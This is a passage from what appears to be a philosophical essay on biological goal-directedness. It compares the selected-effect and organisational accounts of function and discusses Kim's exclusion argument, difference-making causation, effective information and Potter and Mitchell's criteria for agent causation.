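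Desmond first sets out the sceptic's position, which is that the mechanism explains everything, and then offers his own. If each combination of stimuli Γ leads to one behaviour B, so that B = f(Γ), and one can compute f, then the organism amounts to a long list of commands of the form "if this happens, do that". For *E. coli*, Γ would have to include the stimuli of the past few seconds, and f would have to give a probability of tumbling, but the sceptic could accept both changes. Biologists can describe the whole process from receptor to flagellum without using the word "goal", and the description lets them predict more than the goal does. Someone who knew only that *E. coli* seeks food would not expect it to swim towards a form of aspartate that it cannot eat.

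Swimming towards useless aspartate seems to be a mistake, yet CheA, CheY and the motors work in the same way as when the bacterium swims towards the ordinary kind. A sceptic can answer that the word "mistake" only expresses our interest in what bacteria eat. Anyone who thinks the bacterium itself has made a mistake needs a standard that belongs to the bacterium, and the steps from receptor to flagellum do not supply one.

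## Where the goal comes from: natural selection or self-maintenance

A stone that falls down a well and lodges on a ledge has not made a mistake by failing to reach the bottom. If *E. coli* makes a mistake when it swims towards aspartate that is useless to it, something other than a person must set the standard it fails to meet. Philosophers have looked for the source of such standards mainly in the history of an organism's ancestors and in the way the organism keeps itself going.

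Most of their theories are about the functions of parts. A function is what a part is for, and it sets a standard that the part can fail to meet, as when a heart fails to pump. A part can have a function without having a goal, since a blocked heart does not look for another way to move the blood. But we can extend a theory of functions to goals, because if we know what an animal's eyes, legs and habits are for, we can usually work out what the animal is trying to do when it uses them.

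According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, a theory of biological function should show how the effects of hearts can help explain why hearts exist. It should also distinguish the effect a heart is *supposed* to have, pumping blood, from its other effects, such as making a thumping noise and adding a little to the body's weight.

### Effects that selection favoured

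In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. Their thumping also results from their being there, but it does not explain why animals have hearts.

The definition is too broad. In a counterexample by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, yet releasing gas is not the leak's function. The definition also seems to explain a thing's existence by its later effects, but a particular heart cannot exist because of pumping it will do later.

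Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with both problems by appealing to natural selection. On their selected-effect account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of it. My heart exists because my ancestors had hearts that pumped blood, which helped them leave offspring. The leak has no function on this account because it has no ancestors.

The account also applies to the receptor Tar, which detects aspartate in *E. coli*. Suppose that ancestral cells with Tar spent more time near aspartate they could use, and therefore left more descendants. Then Tar's function is to bring the cell to usable aspartate. When the cell swims towards the useless form, it goes wrong by a standard set by its evolutionary history, because the movement does not have the effect for which selection favoured the receptor.

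Mossio and colleagues credit the selected-effect account with explaining malfunction. A stopped heart descends from hearts that pumped, so it still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. The account also distinguishes functions from accidental benefits. Heart sounds benefit patients by helping doctors diagnose disease, but this benefit did not help our ancestors have more children. The drawback is that a heart's function does not depend on what the heart can do now. If two hearts were identical but only one had the right ancestors, only that one would have a function.

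### Effects that keep the organism going

Some philosophers base a part's function on what it does now. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a part has a function when it gives its owner a propensity to survive better. Peter McLaughlin objected that for almost any effect of a part, one can imagine a situation, even in the animal's natural habitat, where that effect would help the animal survive. Every part would then have an endless list of functions.

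Mossio and colleagues want a theory that looks at the present and still explains why the part is there. Their organisational account builds on the closure of constraints, in which the parts of an organism maintain one another. A part has a function if three things are true:

- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to;
- that organisation in turn maintains the part;
- the system has different parts that contribute in different ways.

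In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) combine the first two conditions by defining a function as a trait's contribution to maintaining the organisation that maintains the trait.

The heart carries oxygen to the body's cells, including its own muscle cells, and the body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. Its thumping contributes nothing to this loop. Tar leads the bacterium to food, which the bacterium uses to make more Tar. Moreno and Mossio, whom Babcock and McShea quote, also apply the idea to whole movements, describing a movement such as chemotaxis as a response to some feature of the surroundings that matters for the organism's self-maintenance. Useless aspartate does not matter for the cell's self-maintenance, so swimming towards it achieves nothing for the cell. On this account, the standard is whatever the system must do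 to go on existing.

The two accounts nearly always agree about ordinary hearts and receptors, because selection tends to favour parts that keep organisms alive. To tell which account of goals is better, we need cases where what a part was selected for differs from what it does to maintain the organism.

### A duplicate, a deceived insect and a fatal mating season

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson used the story to argue that Swampman's words would mean nothing, because Swampman had never learned them. Philosophers of biology later asked whether Swampman's heart would have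 a function.

On the selected-effect account it would not, because selection did not produce it. The same is true of a duplicate bacterium that lightning assembled in a pond. It would lengthen its runs when aspartate increased and end up in the same places as an ordinary *E. coli*, but it could neither succeed nor fail at finding food. Its descendants might acquire functions once they varied and selection favoured some over others. On the organisational account, the duplicate's receptors have functions almost at once, as soon as the cell begins to maintain them.

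Neander accepted that Swampman's parts would have no functions. She took the selected-effect account as a theory of the concept biologists use to explain real organisms, all of which have histories, and she did not think that intuitions about impossible coincidences could refute it. This is a fair defence of the account as a theory of biological functions, but it is less convincing for goals. The duplicate bacterium would do everything that led us to ascribe a goal to the original, including finding its way back after a disturbance. The problem also arises for real systems. Selection needs things that already reproduce with variation, so the parts of the first self-maintaining systems would have had no functions either, however well those systems kept themselves going.

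Evolutionary history gives a better account of the insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets. Their behaviour alone could not settle whether they were failing to reach water or succeeding in laying on a shiny surface. Biologists call this an ecological trap, in which a cue that used to indicate a good habitat no longer does. Ancestral insects that responded to the cue left more offspring because it led them to water. This history gives us a reason to say that an insect that lays on a car, where its eggs die, has failed.

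The reason is not conclusive, because selection favoured a whole chain of effects. Responding to reflected light led the insect's ancestors to flat, shiny surfaces, which were water, so their eggs hatched and they had more descendants. The insect on the car has found a shiny surface but not water, so we can't use its history to show that it has failed until we say which effect is the goal. If the goal were the last effect, more descendants, then every animal would have the same goal and every childless animal would have failed at everything it did.

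The organisational account has a different difficulty with eggs, because laying them does nothing to maintain the insect, whether they land on water or on metal. The male *Antechinus* is a harder case, since his frantic mating destroys the organisation that maintains him. If an organism's goal is to keep itself going, this mating is a failure, but on the selected-effect account it is a success because males that mated this way left more offspring.

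Saborido and colleagues therefore extend the organisational account across generations. They count parent and offspring as stages of one organisation that outlasts each individual and that mating helps to maintain. This gives the right answer for *Antechinus*, but it makes the account much more like the natural-selection account. The obvious reason to count the father and his young as the same organisation is that the young descend from him and resemble him for that reason, and the organisational account was supposed to work without facts about descent.

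Even the extension does not cover every case. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that the organisational account cannot give a function to the machinery by which cells kill themselves. That machinery might have a function in an animal, where a cell's death can help to maintain the animal. But some bacteria also kill themselves when a virus infects them, before the virus can multiply, which protects their neighbours. The dead cell has maintained neither itself nor any offspring. Holt proposes that a trait may have a function either for the system it belongs to or for other systems of the same type.

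| Case | Selected-effect account | Organisational account, individual only | Organisational account, with offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart pumps blood | Success | Success | Success |
| *E. coli* swims towards useless aspartate | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| A duplicate bacterium without ancestors finds food | Neither | Success | Success |
| An insect lays its eggs on a car | Failure, if the goal is to reach water | Neither | Failure |
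| A male *Antechinus* mates and dies | Success | Failure | Success |
| An infected bacterium kills itself and protects its relatives | Success | Failure | Failure, unless the relatives count too |

The selected-effect account best fits the last three cases, which are the ones biologists encounter. The organisational account fits the duplicate better. The duplicate is imaginary, but it raises a real question about the first living things.

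### Is goal-directedness the same as adaptation?

DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* that, outside psychology, goals come only from natural selection. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One depends on mental representations of goals, which only a few animals with complex brains have. The other is adaptation, in which an organism's goals are the outcomes that increase its inclusive fitness, meaning its success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. They conclude that, beyond adaptation, yeast, ferns and mammals share no property that a concept of agency could describe.

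DiFrisco and Gawne argue partly by challenging anyone who thinks that organisms have goals of their own, beyond adaptation, to name a goal that differs from those produced by selection. People do set themselves such goals, for example in sport, but doing so takes a human mind. Insects on car bonnets and animals that try to mate with the wrong species seem to pursue goals that harm them. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that the mechanism behind such behaviour is goal-directed only because of past selection, and has since met unfamiliar conditions or broken down.

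Ball replies that selection is a precondition for goal-directedness but does not explain how goal-directedness works. Nobody would explain vision by selection alone and leave out optics and the nervous system. DiFrisco and Gawne state that seeking goals is due to past selection and is therefore equivalent to adaptation. Ball tests this statement by replacing "seeking goals" with "hunger". Hunger is also due to past selection, but it does not follow that hunger *is* adaptation, or that biologists may stop asking what produces it in the brain.

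Ball is right that being an adaptation and being goal-directed cannot be equivalent. A tortoise's shell is an adaptation, but it does not pursue anything or try another way when something blocks it. DiFrisco and Gawne could narrow their claim to adaptations that work by feedback, which they discuss elsewhere in the paper. But then the feedback, not its ancestry, makes an organism goal-directed now, because a duplicate with the same feedback and no ancestors would return to its course after a disturbance just as reliably.

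This reply doesn't address the stronger half of their argument, their question about what determines *which* outcome is the goal. Ball concedes that this is a good question. He answers that circuits in the fox's brain govern the chase, so we can detect its goal even when the hare escapes. That works for the fox because we can see what would make it stop. But a complete description of the nervous system of the insect on the car would show what triggers it to lay eggs, not whether the eggs are in the right place. Ball himself says that "evolution introduces goals", which is close to his opponents' view.

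### What could have a goal at all?

To test which things are candidates for having goals, Bourrat and Barron imagine moving a thing at random within its normal surroundings. They consider only two goals, survival and reproduction. The table gives their results, from genes to colonies.

| What is moved | What happens to it | Candidate for goals? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene, within the nucleus | The cell generally does not copy it, because it lacks the DNA sequence where copying starts | No |
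| A chromosome, within the nucleus | The cell can copy it, because it carries its own starting points | In a limited sense |
| An autonomous retrotransposon, within the cell | It encodes the proteins that copy it into new places in the genome | Yes |
| A cell, within the body | Many cells survive for a time and some divide, but long motor neurons do not | Often |
| An organ, within the body | It dies unless someone reconnects it to the blood supply and other systems | No |
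| An animal, plant or fungus | It can usually live and reproduce | Yes |
| A honeybee colony | It prospers, as beekeepers know from moving hives | Yes |

Most tissues also fail to maintain themselves. A skin graft dies without enough blood vessels beneath it, though small pieces of tissue and tissue from simple animals survive more easily. Even lab-grown meat survives only under special laboratory conditions.

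The test explains why a heart can have a function without having a goal. The heart needs a particular place in a larger system, and that system, rather than the heart, could be trying to survive. Bourrat and Barron acknowledge that the result depends on which surroundings one chooses, and that there is no general rule for choosing them. For example, a chromosome passes the test in the nucleus but fails it in the rest of the cell. A retrotransposon that cannot make its own copying proteins passes only if others in the cell make them.

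The test gives some odd results. A stretch of DNA that copies itself is a candidate, while a sterile worker bee, which leaves the hive, finds flowers and returns, fails the half of the test that concerns reproduction. The two main accounts of goals are based on self-maintenance and reproduction, and the test includes both, so it cannot be used to decide between them either. We can use it to find things that may have goals, but not to determine what makes an outcome one of their goals.

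### An inner estimate of fitness

J. H. van Hateren of the University of Groningen thinks that ordinary Darwinian evolution gives organisms only apparent goals, and that real goals require something more inside the organism. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, conjectures that every organism contains a process that estimates its own fitness, here meaning its current tendency to survive and reproduce. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* suggests that a lack of nutrients or signs of an attack by amoebae might lower a bacterium's estimate. The lower the estimate, the larger the random changes the organism makes in its behaviour or passes on in its genes. An organism that is doing badly therefore changes quickly, while one that is doing well changes little, although no individual change is directed at a goal. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation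 and the origin of meaning*, simulated 100 pairs of competing populations, and those that adjusted their mutation rate in this way gradually drove out those with a fixed rate. Real cells do mutate faster under stress, but van Hateren admits that there is no direct evidence for a general fitness estimate. The proposal does give the organism an internal state that can be wrong, because the estimate can differ from its actual fitness. It is less clear why high fitness should be the organism's *goal*, since the model contains only a tendency to change less when the estimate is high.

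### Direction from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea instead look outside the organism, and hold that a thing is goal-directed when a larger physical field around it guides it. A dung beetle rolls its ball straight away from the dung pile, past stones and through grass, by following the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Beetles lost their way when experimenters fitted them with shields that hid the sky. No mechanism in the beetle contains the information about which way to go, so Babcock and McShea conclude that the direction comes from the light. Cells in an embryo similarly take their direction from chemical gradients much larger than themselves. This account helps explain how organisms recover from errors, but not what makes something an error, since the sky guides a beetle equally well whether or not leaving the pile is good for it. Babcock and McShea also accept that a rock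 falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it, and that a hurricane has some agency, because its large rotation directs its eye. On this view the rock on the ledge has missed its goal just as much as the bacterium has, so the view loses the distinction that a theory of goals was meant to explain.

### Does every theory smuggle in its standard?

Non-reductive naturalists, who think that words about agents can't be translated into physical terms, object to all these theories. They argue that a theorist who tries to derive a standard of success from causes alone may use a word that already implies such a standard, and so assume what needed explaining. Without such words, the theory provides no basis for distinguishing success from failure.

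*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) recounts that in 1974 Ernst Mayr declared the problem of teleology solved. He called a process goal-directed if its direction comes from a program, and he thought that organisms carry such a program in their genes. But a program consists of instructions, which can be carried out wrongly. If "program" means only whatever in the genes controls development, then a mutation that causes a disease is also part of the program, and the disease is a correct result of running it.

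"Information" has the same two senses. Measured in bits, CheA's activity carries information about the useless aspartate just as it does about the ordinary kind. To say that the signal misleads the cell, we also have to say what the signal is for. "Function" has these two senses too. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its contribution to some ability of the larger system, without mentioning benefit. This definition assumes no purpose, but Mossio and colleagues point out that it cannot separate functions from harmful effects. For example, a tumour's blood vessels contribute to its ability to grow, so the definition counts that contribution as a function.

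The selected-effect account escapes the first half of the dilemma, because one can describe natural selection by saying which variants had more descendants and why, without calling any of them better. The account also distinguishes a heart that pumps from one that has stopped. A critic will say that it shows only that the stopped heart differs from its ancestors, and that such a difference is not a failure. Mark Bedau's example of clay crystals strengthens this objection. Suppose that crystals grow, break up and pass on irregularities in their structure, and that one irregularity spreads because it helps them stick to the bed of a stream. If a crystal with that irregularity washes away, it differs from its ancestors just as the stopped heart does, but few people would say that it has failed at anything. Anyone who excludes crystals because nothing is good or bad *for* them is using a standard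 that does not come from selection.

The organisational account has trouble explaining malfunction. A stopped heart no longer helps to maintain the body, so by the account's definition it seems to have no function, and something without a function cannot malfunction. A defender can answer that hearts as a type help to maintain the body, but then has to say what makes the stopped one a heart, and the easiest answer is again its ancestry.

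Critics also question whether the word "maintain" is free of value judgements. Holt argues that McLaughlin's version of the account rests on one, since it treats persistence as the only good of a living system. Van Hateren similarly objects that calling survival a goal assumes that existing is better than not existing, which is no part of physics. Saborido and Moreno write that the very fact of life implies norms that embody objective values, but the critics question whether it does.

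A more cautious defender can make the standard conditional, saying only that the heart must pump if the organism is to go on existing. This states a causal fact without judging that the organism should exist. But similar facts hold of everything. The air must stay cold if a snowman is to go on existing, yet a snowman that melts has not failed. The organisational theorist can reply that an organism's own activity produces the conditions it needs, whereas a snowman does nothing to keep the air cold. This physical difference is a reason to say that the condition belongs to the organism itself, but it does not prove that the organism ought to meet it.

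A theory of agency does not need such a proof either. A system has a goal only if there is a fact about which outcome its acts succeed or fail in reaching, but that outcome need not be good. A burglar who cannot open a safe has failed, even though it would have been no better if he had succeeded. The dilemma defeats both accounts if a goal requires real values in nature, but not if it requires only a standard that can be stated without words that already imply an agent, because ancestry and self-maintenance each supply such a standard.

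The objection keeps some force because natural selection and self-maintenance supply different goals. Two biologists could agree on all the facts about a male *Antechinus*, including his ancestors' offspring and the state of his liver, and still disagree about whether his last two weeks were a success. Nahas avoids the choice by starting from agents, which he takes to be systems that pursue a particular way of life. These males live through a short, frantic season and then die, and because that is their way of life, on his account they succeed. But "pursue" already presupposes an agent, so a theorist who starts there has accepted the non-reductive naturalists' conclusion.

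## Whether an agent causes anything its molecules do not

Even if biologists agreed on what a male *Antechinus* is trying to do in his last two weeks of life, they could still explain each of his movements by what happens to the ions, proteins and nerve cells in his body, without mentioning a goal. If his molecules cause all his movements, he may really have a goal, but it has no effect on what he does. If the goal has its own effect on his molecules, then physics leaves out some of the causes of physical events.

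Philosophers used to ask how an immaterial soul could move a body, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts. Most no longer believe in souls, but they now ask how mental properties could make a difference to a body whose movements already have physical causes. Jaegwon Kim turned this question into the exclusion argument. The argument works just as well for goals, whether or not the agent has a mind.

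### Kim's exclusion argument

Take the cheetah again as it turns left to catch the gazelle. Let G be its having that goal, and let P be the exact state of its molecules at that moment. The following premises adapt a short summary of the argument by Gebharter (2024):

1. Distinctness: G is not the same thing as P, because the cheetah could have had the same goal with its molecules in a slightly different state.
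2. Dependence: the cheetah could not have had a different goal without some physical difference. (Philosophers say that goals "supervene" on physical facts.)
3. Causal completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that is present at the same time also causes it, unless the event has two independent causes.
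5. No regular double causation: agents' movements do not generally have two independent causes.

The turn is a physical event, so by completeness it has a sufficient physical cause, which we can take to be the physical state P. The goal G is distinct from P, so by exclusion G could also be a cause only if the turn had two independent causes. It does not, so G does not cause the turn. By dependence, any goal comes with a physical state that fixes it, which is why P is always present as an alternative cause to G.

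Completeness is an empirical claim. According to *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure*, philosophers usually defend it by saying that physics has produced many cases that confirm it and none that count against it. Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, describes the causal argument for physicalism, which relies on completeness, as empirical. There is also evidence from physiology. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter and found that their heat output matched the energy released from their food to within about one percent. A vital force that supplied extra energy should have produced a surplus. The experiment could not have detected Driesch's entelechy, however, which was not supposed to add energy.

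*Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's view that double causation in such cases "seems absurd". Double causation does sometimes happen, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies explain why a goal and its molecular state are unlike the two shots. If one soldier had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the prisoner, but nobody can remove the cheetah's goal and leave all its molecules as they are.

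One can avoid the conclusion by denying distinctness. Perhaps this cheetah's having its goal now simply *is* its molecules' being in state P. The goal then causes the turn, but only because it is the molecular state. Dualists and most believers in strong emergence deny completeness instead. Non-reductive physicalists accept both distinctness and completeness and still count the goal as a cause, so they usually attack the exclusion premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes the exclusion problem as the leading objection to their view.

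### Red, scarlet and what makes the difference

In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for this, because everything scarlet is red. But it would be misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one.

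List and Menzies turn this into a general test. F makes a difference to E if two things are true:

- in every relevantly similar situation with F, E occurs;
- in every relevantly similar situation without F, E does not occur.

The test excludes causes that are too specific and causes that are not specific enough. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking more than 50 is not specific enough, because 100 would have failed, and taking exactly 150 is too specific, because 200 would also have worked.

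The same test applies to the cheetah.

| Candidate cause | With it | Without it | Does it make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is red | The pigeon pecks | The pigeon does not peck | Yes |
| The target is scarlet | The pigeon pecks | The pigeon still pecks if the target is another red | No |
| The cheetah has the goal of catching the gazelle | It turns left | It rests, or guards its cub | Yes |
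| The cheetah's molecules are in exactly state P | It turns left | It still turns left if they are in another state that gives it the same goal | No |

The exclusion premise is false if "cause" means what makes the difference. In that sense G, not P, causes the turn, even though P is sufficient for it. Completeness still holds, because the turn has a sufficient physical condition.

List and Menzies also discuss an experiment that Woodward (2008) had brought into the debate in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average,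 so a monkey could have had the same intention with its neurons firing in a different order. If it would then have made the same reach, its intention, rather than the exact sequence of firing, made the difference to where it reached.

These results depend on which situations count as similar. List and Menzies assume that if the exact neural state had been absent, another state with the same intention would have taken its place. This is reasonable for a state so specific that moving one ion would end it. But if someone had trained the pigeon to peck only at scarlet, the target's being scarlet would make the difference and its being red would not. Both the goal and its physical realisation can be causes if any small change in that realisation would stop the movement. So whether goals cause anything has to be worked out for each system and can't be settled by a general principle.

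*E. coli* seems to provide cases of both kinds, if we extend the test to events that depend on chance. Whether a cell tumbles in a given hundredth of a second may depend on a few molecules colliding at its motors, so its goal, if it has one, does not make the difference. But over a thousand runs, the cell would still drift towards aspartate even if many of those collisions were slightly different. Its goal could therefore help to explain where it ends up, though not why it tumbles at a particular moment.

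#### Two meanings of "cause"

Kim's answer to this reply was that causation is production, in which one thing brings another about, and he thought this was stronger than difference-making. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is, and that if it only means being sufficient for an effect, it is not causation. Taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but the pills make no difference, because he would not get pregnant without them either.

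That objection works against treating production as sufficiency, but there are better accounts of production. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed one in which causal processes carry and exchange conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. The cheetah's molecules exchange energy and momentum, and its goal has none beyond theirs. In this sense the molecules produce the turn by themselves. So whether the goal plays a causal role depends on whether the question is what pushed the muscles or what would have had to be different for the cheetah not to turn.

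Completeness also needs care, because it too uses the word "cause". Menzies, in *The Exclusion Problem, the Determination Relation, and Contrastive Causation*, argues that exclusion holds if it concerns only difference-making causes, and that a non-reductive physicalist can challenge completeness instead. This challenge need not add anything to physics. If the exact state P makes no difference to the turn, that physical event can lack a difference-making cause at that level of detail and still have a sufficient physical condition.

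Critics of the approach also ask how one could test a goal's influence separately from that of the molecules. An experimenter cannot change the cheetah's goal while holding its molecules fixed, so any effect might be due to the physical change instead. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies by examining what one should hold fixed when assessing a causal claim. On the theory he defends, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, and he concludes that properties which supervene on others can be causes. It makes sense to hold a patient's diet fixed in a drug trial, because diet and drug can vary independently, but not to hold scarlet fixed while asking what red does.

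More troublingly, difference-making requires very little. Thomas Kroedel argues that theories of this kind can allow for mental causation even if dualism is true. If non-physical states always varied lawfully with brain states, it could be true that the body would have moved differently if those non-physical states had been different. Difference-making therefore shows that a goal made only of molecules can count as a cause, but it cannot show that the goal is made only of molecules.

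### Effective information

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi tried to measure how much causal work each level of description does. Their measure, effective information, comes from an imaginary experiment. Put the system into each of its possible states equally often and let it run for one step. Effective information is the average number of bits that the state one chose gives about the state that follows:

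effective information = (uncertainty about the next state overall) − (average uncertainty about it once one knows which state was chosen).

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. From state 4, it always stays in 4. If it starts in each state a quarter of the time, it also ends up in each state a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about its next state is log₂4 = 2 bits. When the starting state is known, the uncertainty is log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits for states 1 to 3 and zero for state 4, which averages 0.75·log₂3 ≈ 1.19 bits.

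If we group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B, the system always goes from A to A and from B to B.

| | Four separate states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overall uncertainty | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty that remains | 0.75·log₂3 ≈ 1.19 bits | 0 |
| Effective information | 2 − 0.75·log₂3 ≈ 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

The coarser description distinguishes fewer states but carries more effective information. Hoel and his colleagues call this causal emergence. Knowing whether the system was in state 2 or state 3 does not help predict what it will do next, and grouping the states removes that detail. They concluded that in such cases causation happens at the macro level rather than the micro level. Like List and Menzies, they give up the usual form of exclusion, in which the lower-level cause always rules out the higher-level one.

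Grouping can raise effective information even when there is no randomness. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1 with certainty, and state 4 still leads to itself. The system now ends in state 1 three quarters of the time and in state 4 a quarter of the time, so the overall uncertainty is again about 0.81 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all of that uncertainty, so the effective information is also about 0.81 bits. Grouping the states raises the effective information to 1 bit, as before.

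#### Where does the extra information come from?

The main criticism is that the gain comes from how the theory defines its experiments. With four separate states, the experimenter starts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time. With two groups, the experimenter starts it in B half of the time, even though B contains only state 4, so the two figures come from different experiments.

If the detailed experiment also starts in state 4 half of the time, and in each of the other states a sixth of the time, the overall uncertainty is about 1.79 bits and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so grouping no longer has an advantage. Conversely, if the grouped system starts in A three quarters of the time, it carries only 0.81 bits. In general, if the probabilities of the starting states stay the same, grouping states can never add information about what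 happens next. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised an objection of this kind in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022).

In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel compared choosing a scale to choosing a code. An engineer can get more information through a noisy line by using only signals that the noise does not confuse. Similarly, someone who wants to control the four-state system should use A and B. The comparison is apt, but a good code does not improve the line, and the four-state system can carry at most 1 bit under either description. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the coarse description is a better guide for intervening, but not the claim that the coarse scale has causal powers that the details lack.

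Later work has moved away from relying on one measure. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel reported in 2022 that coarser descriptions can also score higher on more than a dozen other measures of causation. Fernando Rosas and colleagues (2020) proposed a different test, which uses a system's ordinary behaviour to check whether a feature of the whole predicts the future better than the parts do when taken separately. For example, whether an even number of switches are on may predict the next step even though no single switch does. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel stopped looking for a single best scale and divided a system's causal workings among all its scales according to what each adds.

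None of these measures identifies goals. The four-state system isn't trying to stay in A, and a glider is a real pattern but has no destination. Every step of the system also follows the rule for its four states, so the system doesn't violate completeness. A high score at the level of a cheetah's goals would be a reason to explain its behaviour at that level, provided that other evidence had already shown that the cheetah has goals.

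### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Potter and Mitchell ask what would make it literally true, and not just a useful description, that an organism as a whole causes something. They consider whether its apparent effects might be caused entirely by its surroundings, some part of it, its smallest constituents, or its individual beliefs and desires. They propose eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

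| Criterion | What it requires | Rival cause it is mainly meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings | The surroundings |
| Persistence | An organisation that lasts while its material changes | A part |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside the system | The surroundings |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constantly affect one another | A part |
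| Low-level indeterminacy | Microscopic states that do not fix what happens next | The smallest constituents |
| Multiple realisability | Many microscopic states with the same effect | The smallest constituents |
| Historicity | A structure that past selection and learning have shaped | The smallest constituents |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole | Individual beliefs and desires |

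They have good evidence for some of these. A task typically changes activity in the relevant brain areas by only 1 to 2 percent of the background level, so a stimulus modifies activity that was already going on. Metabolism affects chemotaxis in *E. coli*, so the pathway from receptor to motor looks like an isolated chain of causes only if an experimenter holds the rest of the cell constant. This evidence weakens the claim that a single part does everything, but it doesn't weaken Kim's argument, because all the molecules together could still be doing the causing.

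Potter and Mitchell answer Kim with indeterminacy and multiple realisability. In the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, a complete description of a system gives only probabilities for the results of measurements. They think this leaves "causal slack", which organisms can use because selection has given them structures that respond to large-scale patterns. A neuron, for example, fires when enough signals reach it within a short time, often regardless of exactly when each one arrives. They say that if a different microscopic arrangement with the same overall pattern would have had the same effect, the pattern is the cause.

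#### Does an agent need the slack?

They call indeterminacy necessary, though not sufficient, for higher-level causation, but their argument from multiple realisability works without it. List and Menzies reach the same conclusion while explicitly considering only deterministic causation. The second version of the four-state system, in which nothing is random, shows the same gain in effective information as the first. A neuron in a fully deterministic world would still be insensitive to the exact timing of its inputs.

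Indeterminacy doesn't give the agent a causal role either. Suppose that, according to physics, a neuron in a cheetah has a 30 percent chance of firing, given the state of all the cheetah's molecules. If the chance is still 30 percent when the cheetah has a goal, the goal has no effect on it. If the goal raises the chance to 40 percent while the molecules are in the same state, physics has the probabilities wrong. A defender of completeness can allow for chance by saying that physical causes fix the *probability* of every physical event. The exclusion argument can then be restated with probabilities in place of sufficient causes.

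Making agency depend on indeterminacy would also have odd results. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as the pilot-wave theory, are deterministic. If physicists came to accept one of them, that would not show that cheetahs don't act. Indeterminacy may matter to someone who thinks that a free choice must not be settled in advance, but Potter and Mitchell distinguish agent causation from free will.

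Potter and Mitchell's appeal to historicity is a better reply. They distinguish what triggers a response from what explains why the organism responds in that way. A rise in aspartate triggers a longer run in *E. coli*, but past selection explains why the cell responds like this. A description of a single moment cannot include this history. But they go too far when they conclude that neural patterns have causal power *solely* because of what they mean to the organism. The duplicate bacterium in the pond has no such history but swims in exactly the same way. History affected which structure exists today, but the molecules in that structure are enough to make it move.

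They answer the last rival by arguing that only an agent can have beliefs and desires, and that a whole agent's having them, integrated and shaped by its past, *just is* agent causation. This is reasonable, but it equates an agent's causing something with certain of its states having effects, and many of their opponents would accept that.

### Irruption theory

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, think that most attempts to explain goals in physical terms leave goals with no causal role. Their participation criterion requires that behaviour with a goal be distinguishable by measurement, at least in principle, from behaviour without one. They add that the difference must not rest on physiological processes that already have a sufficient explanation. They think Deacon's autocell fails because its chemistry accounts for everything it does.

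Their theory begins with three axioms, from a 2023 paper by Froese:

- an agent's motivations make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour;
- nobody can measure how they do so;
- the material basis does not fully determine the behaviour.

Froese and colleagues argue that purposes should therefore show up in the body as unpredictable changes, which they call irruptions. The body amplifies small irruptions into larger fluctuations, and its organisation turns these into suitable behaviour. They suggest measuring irruptions as temporary increases in the rate at which the body produces entropy, and say that existing research on neural fluctuations fits their theory.

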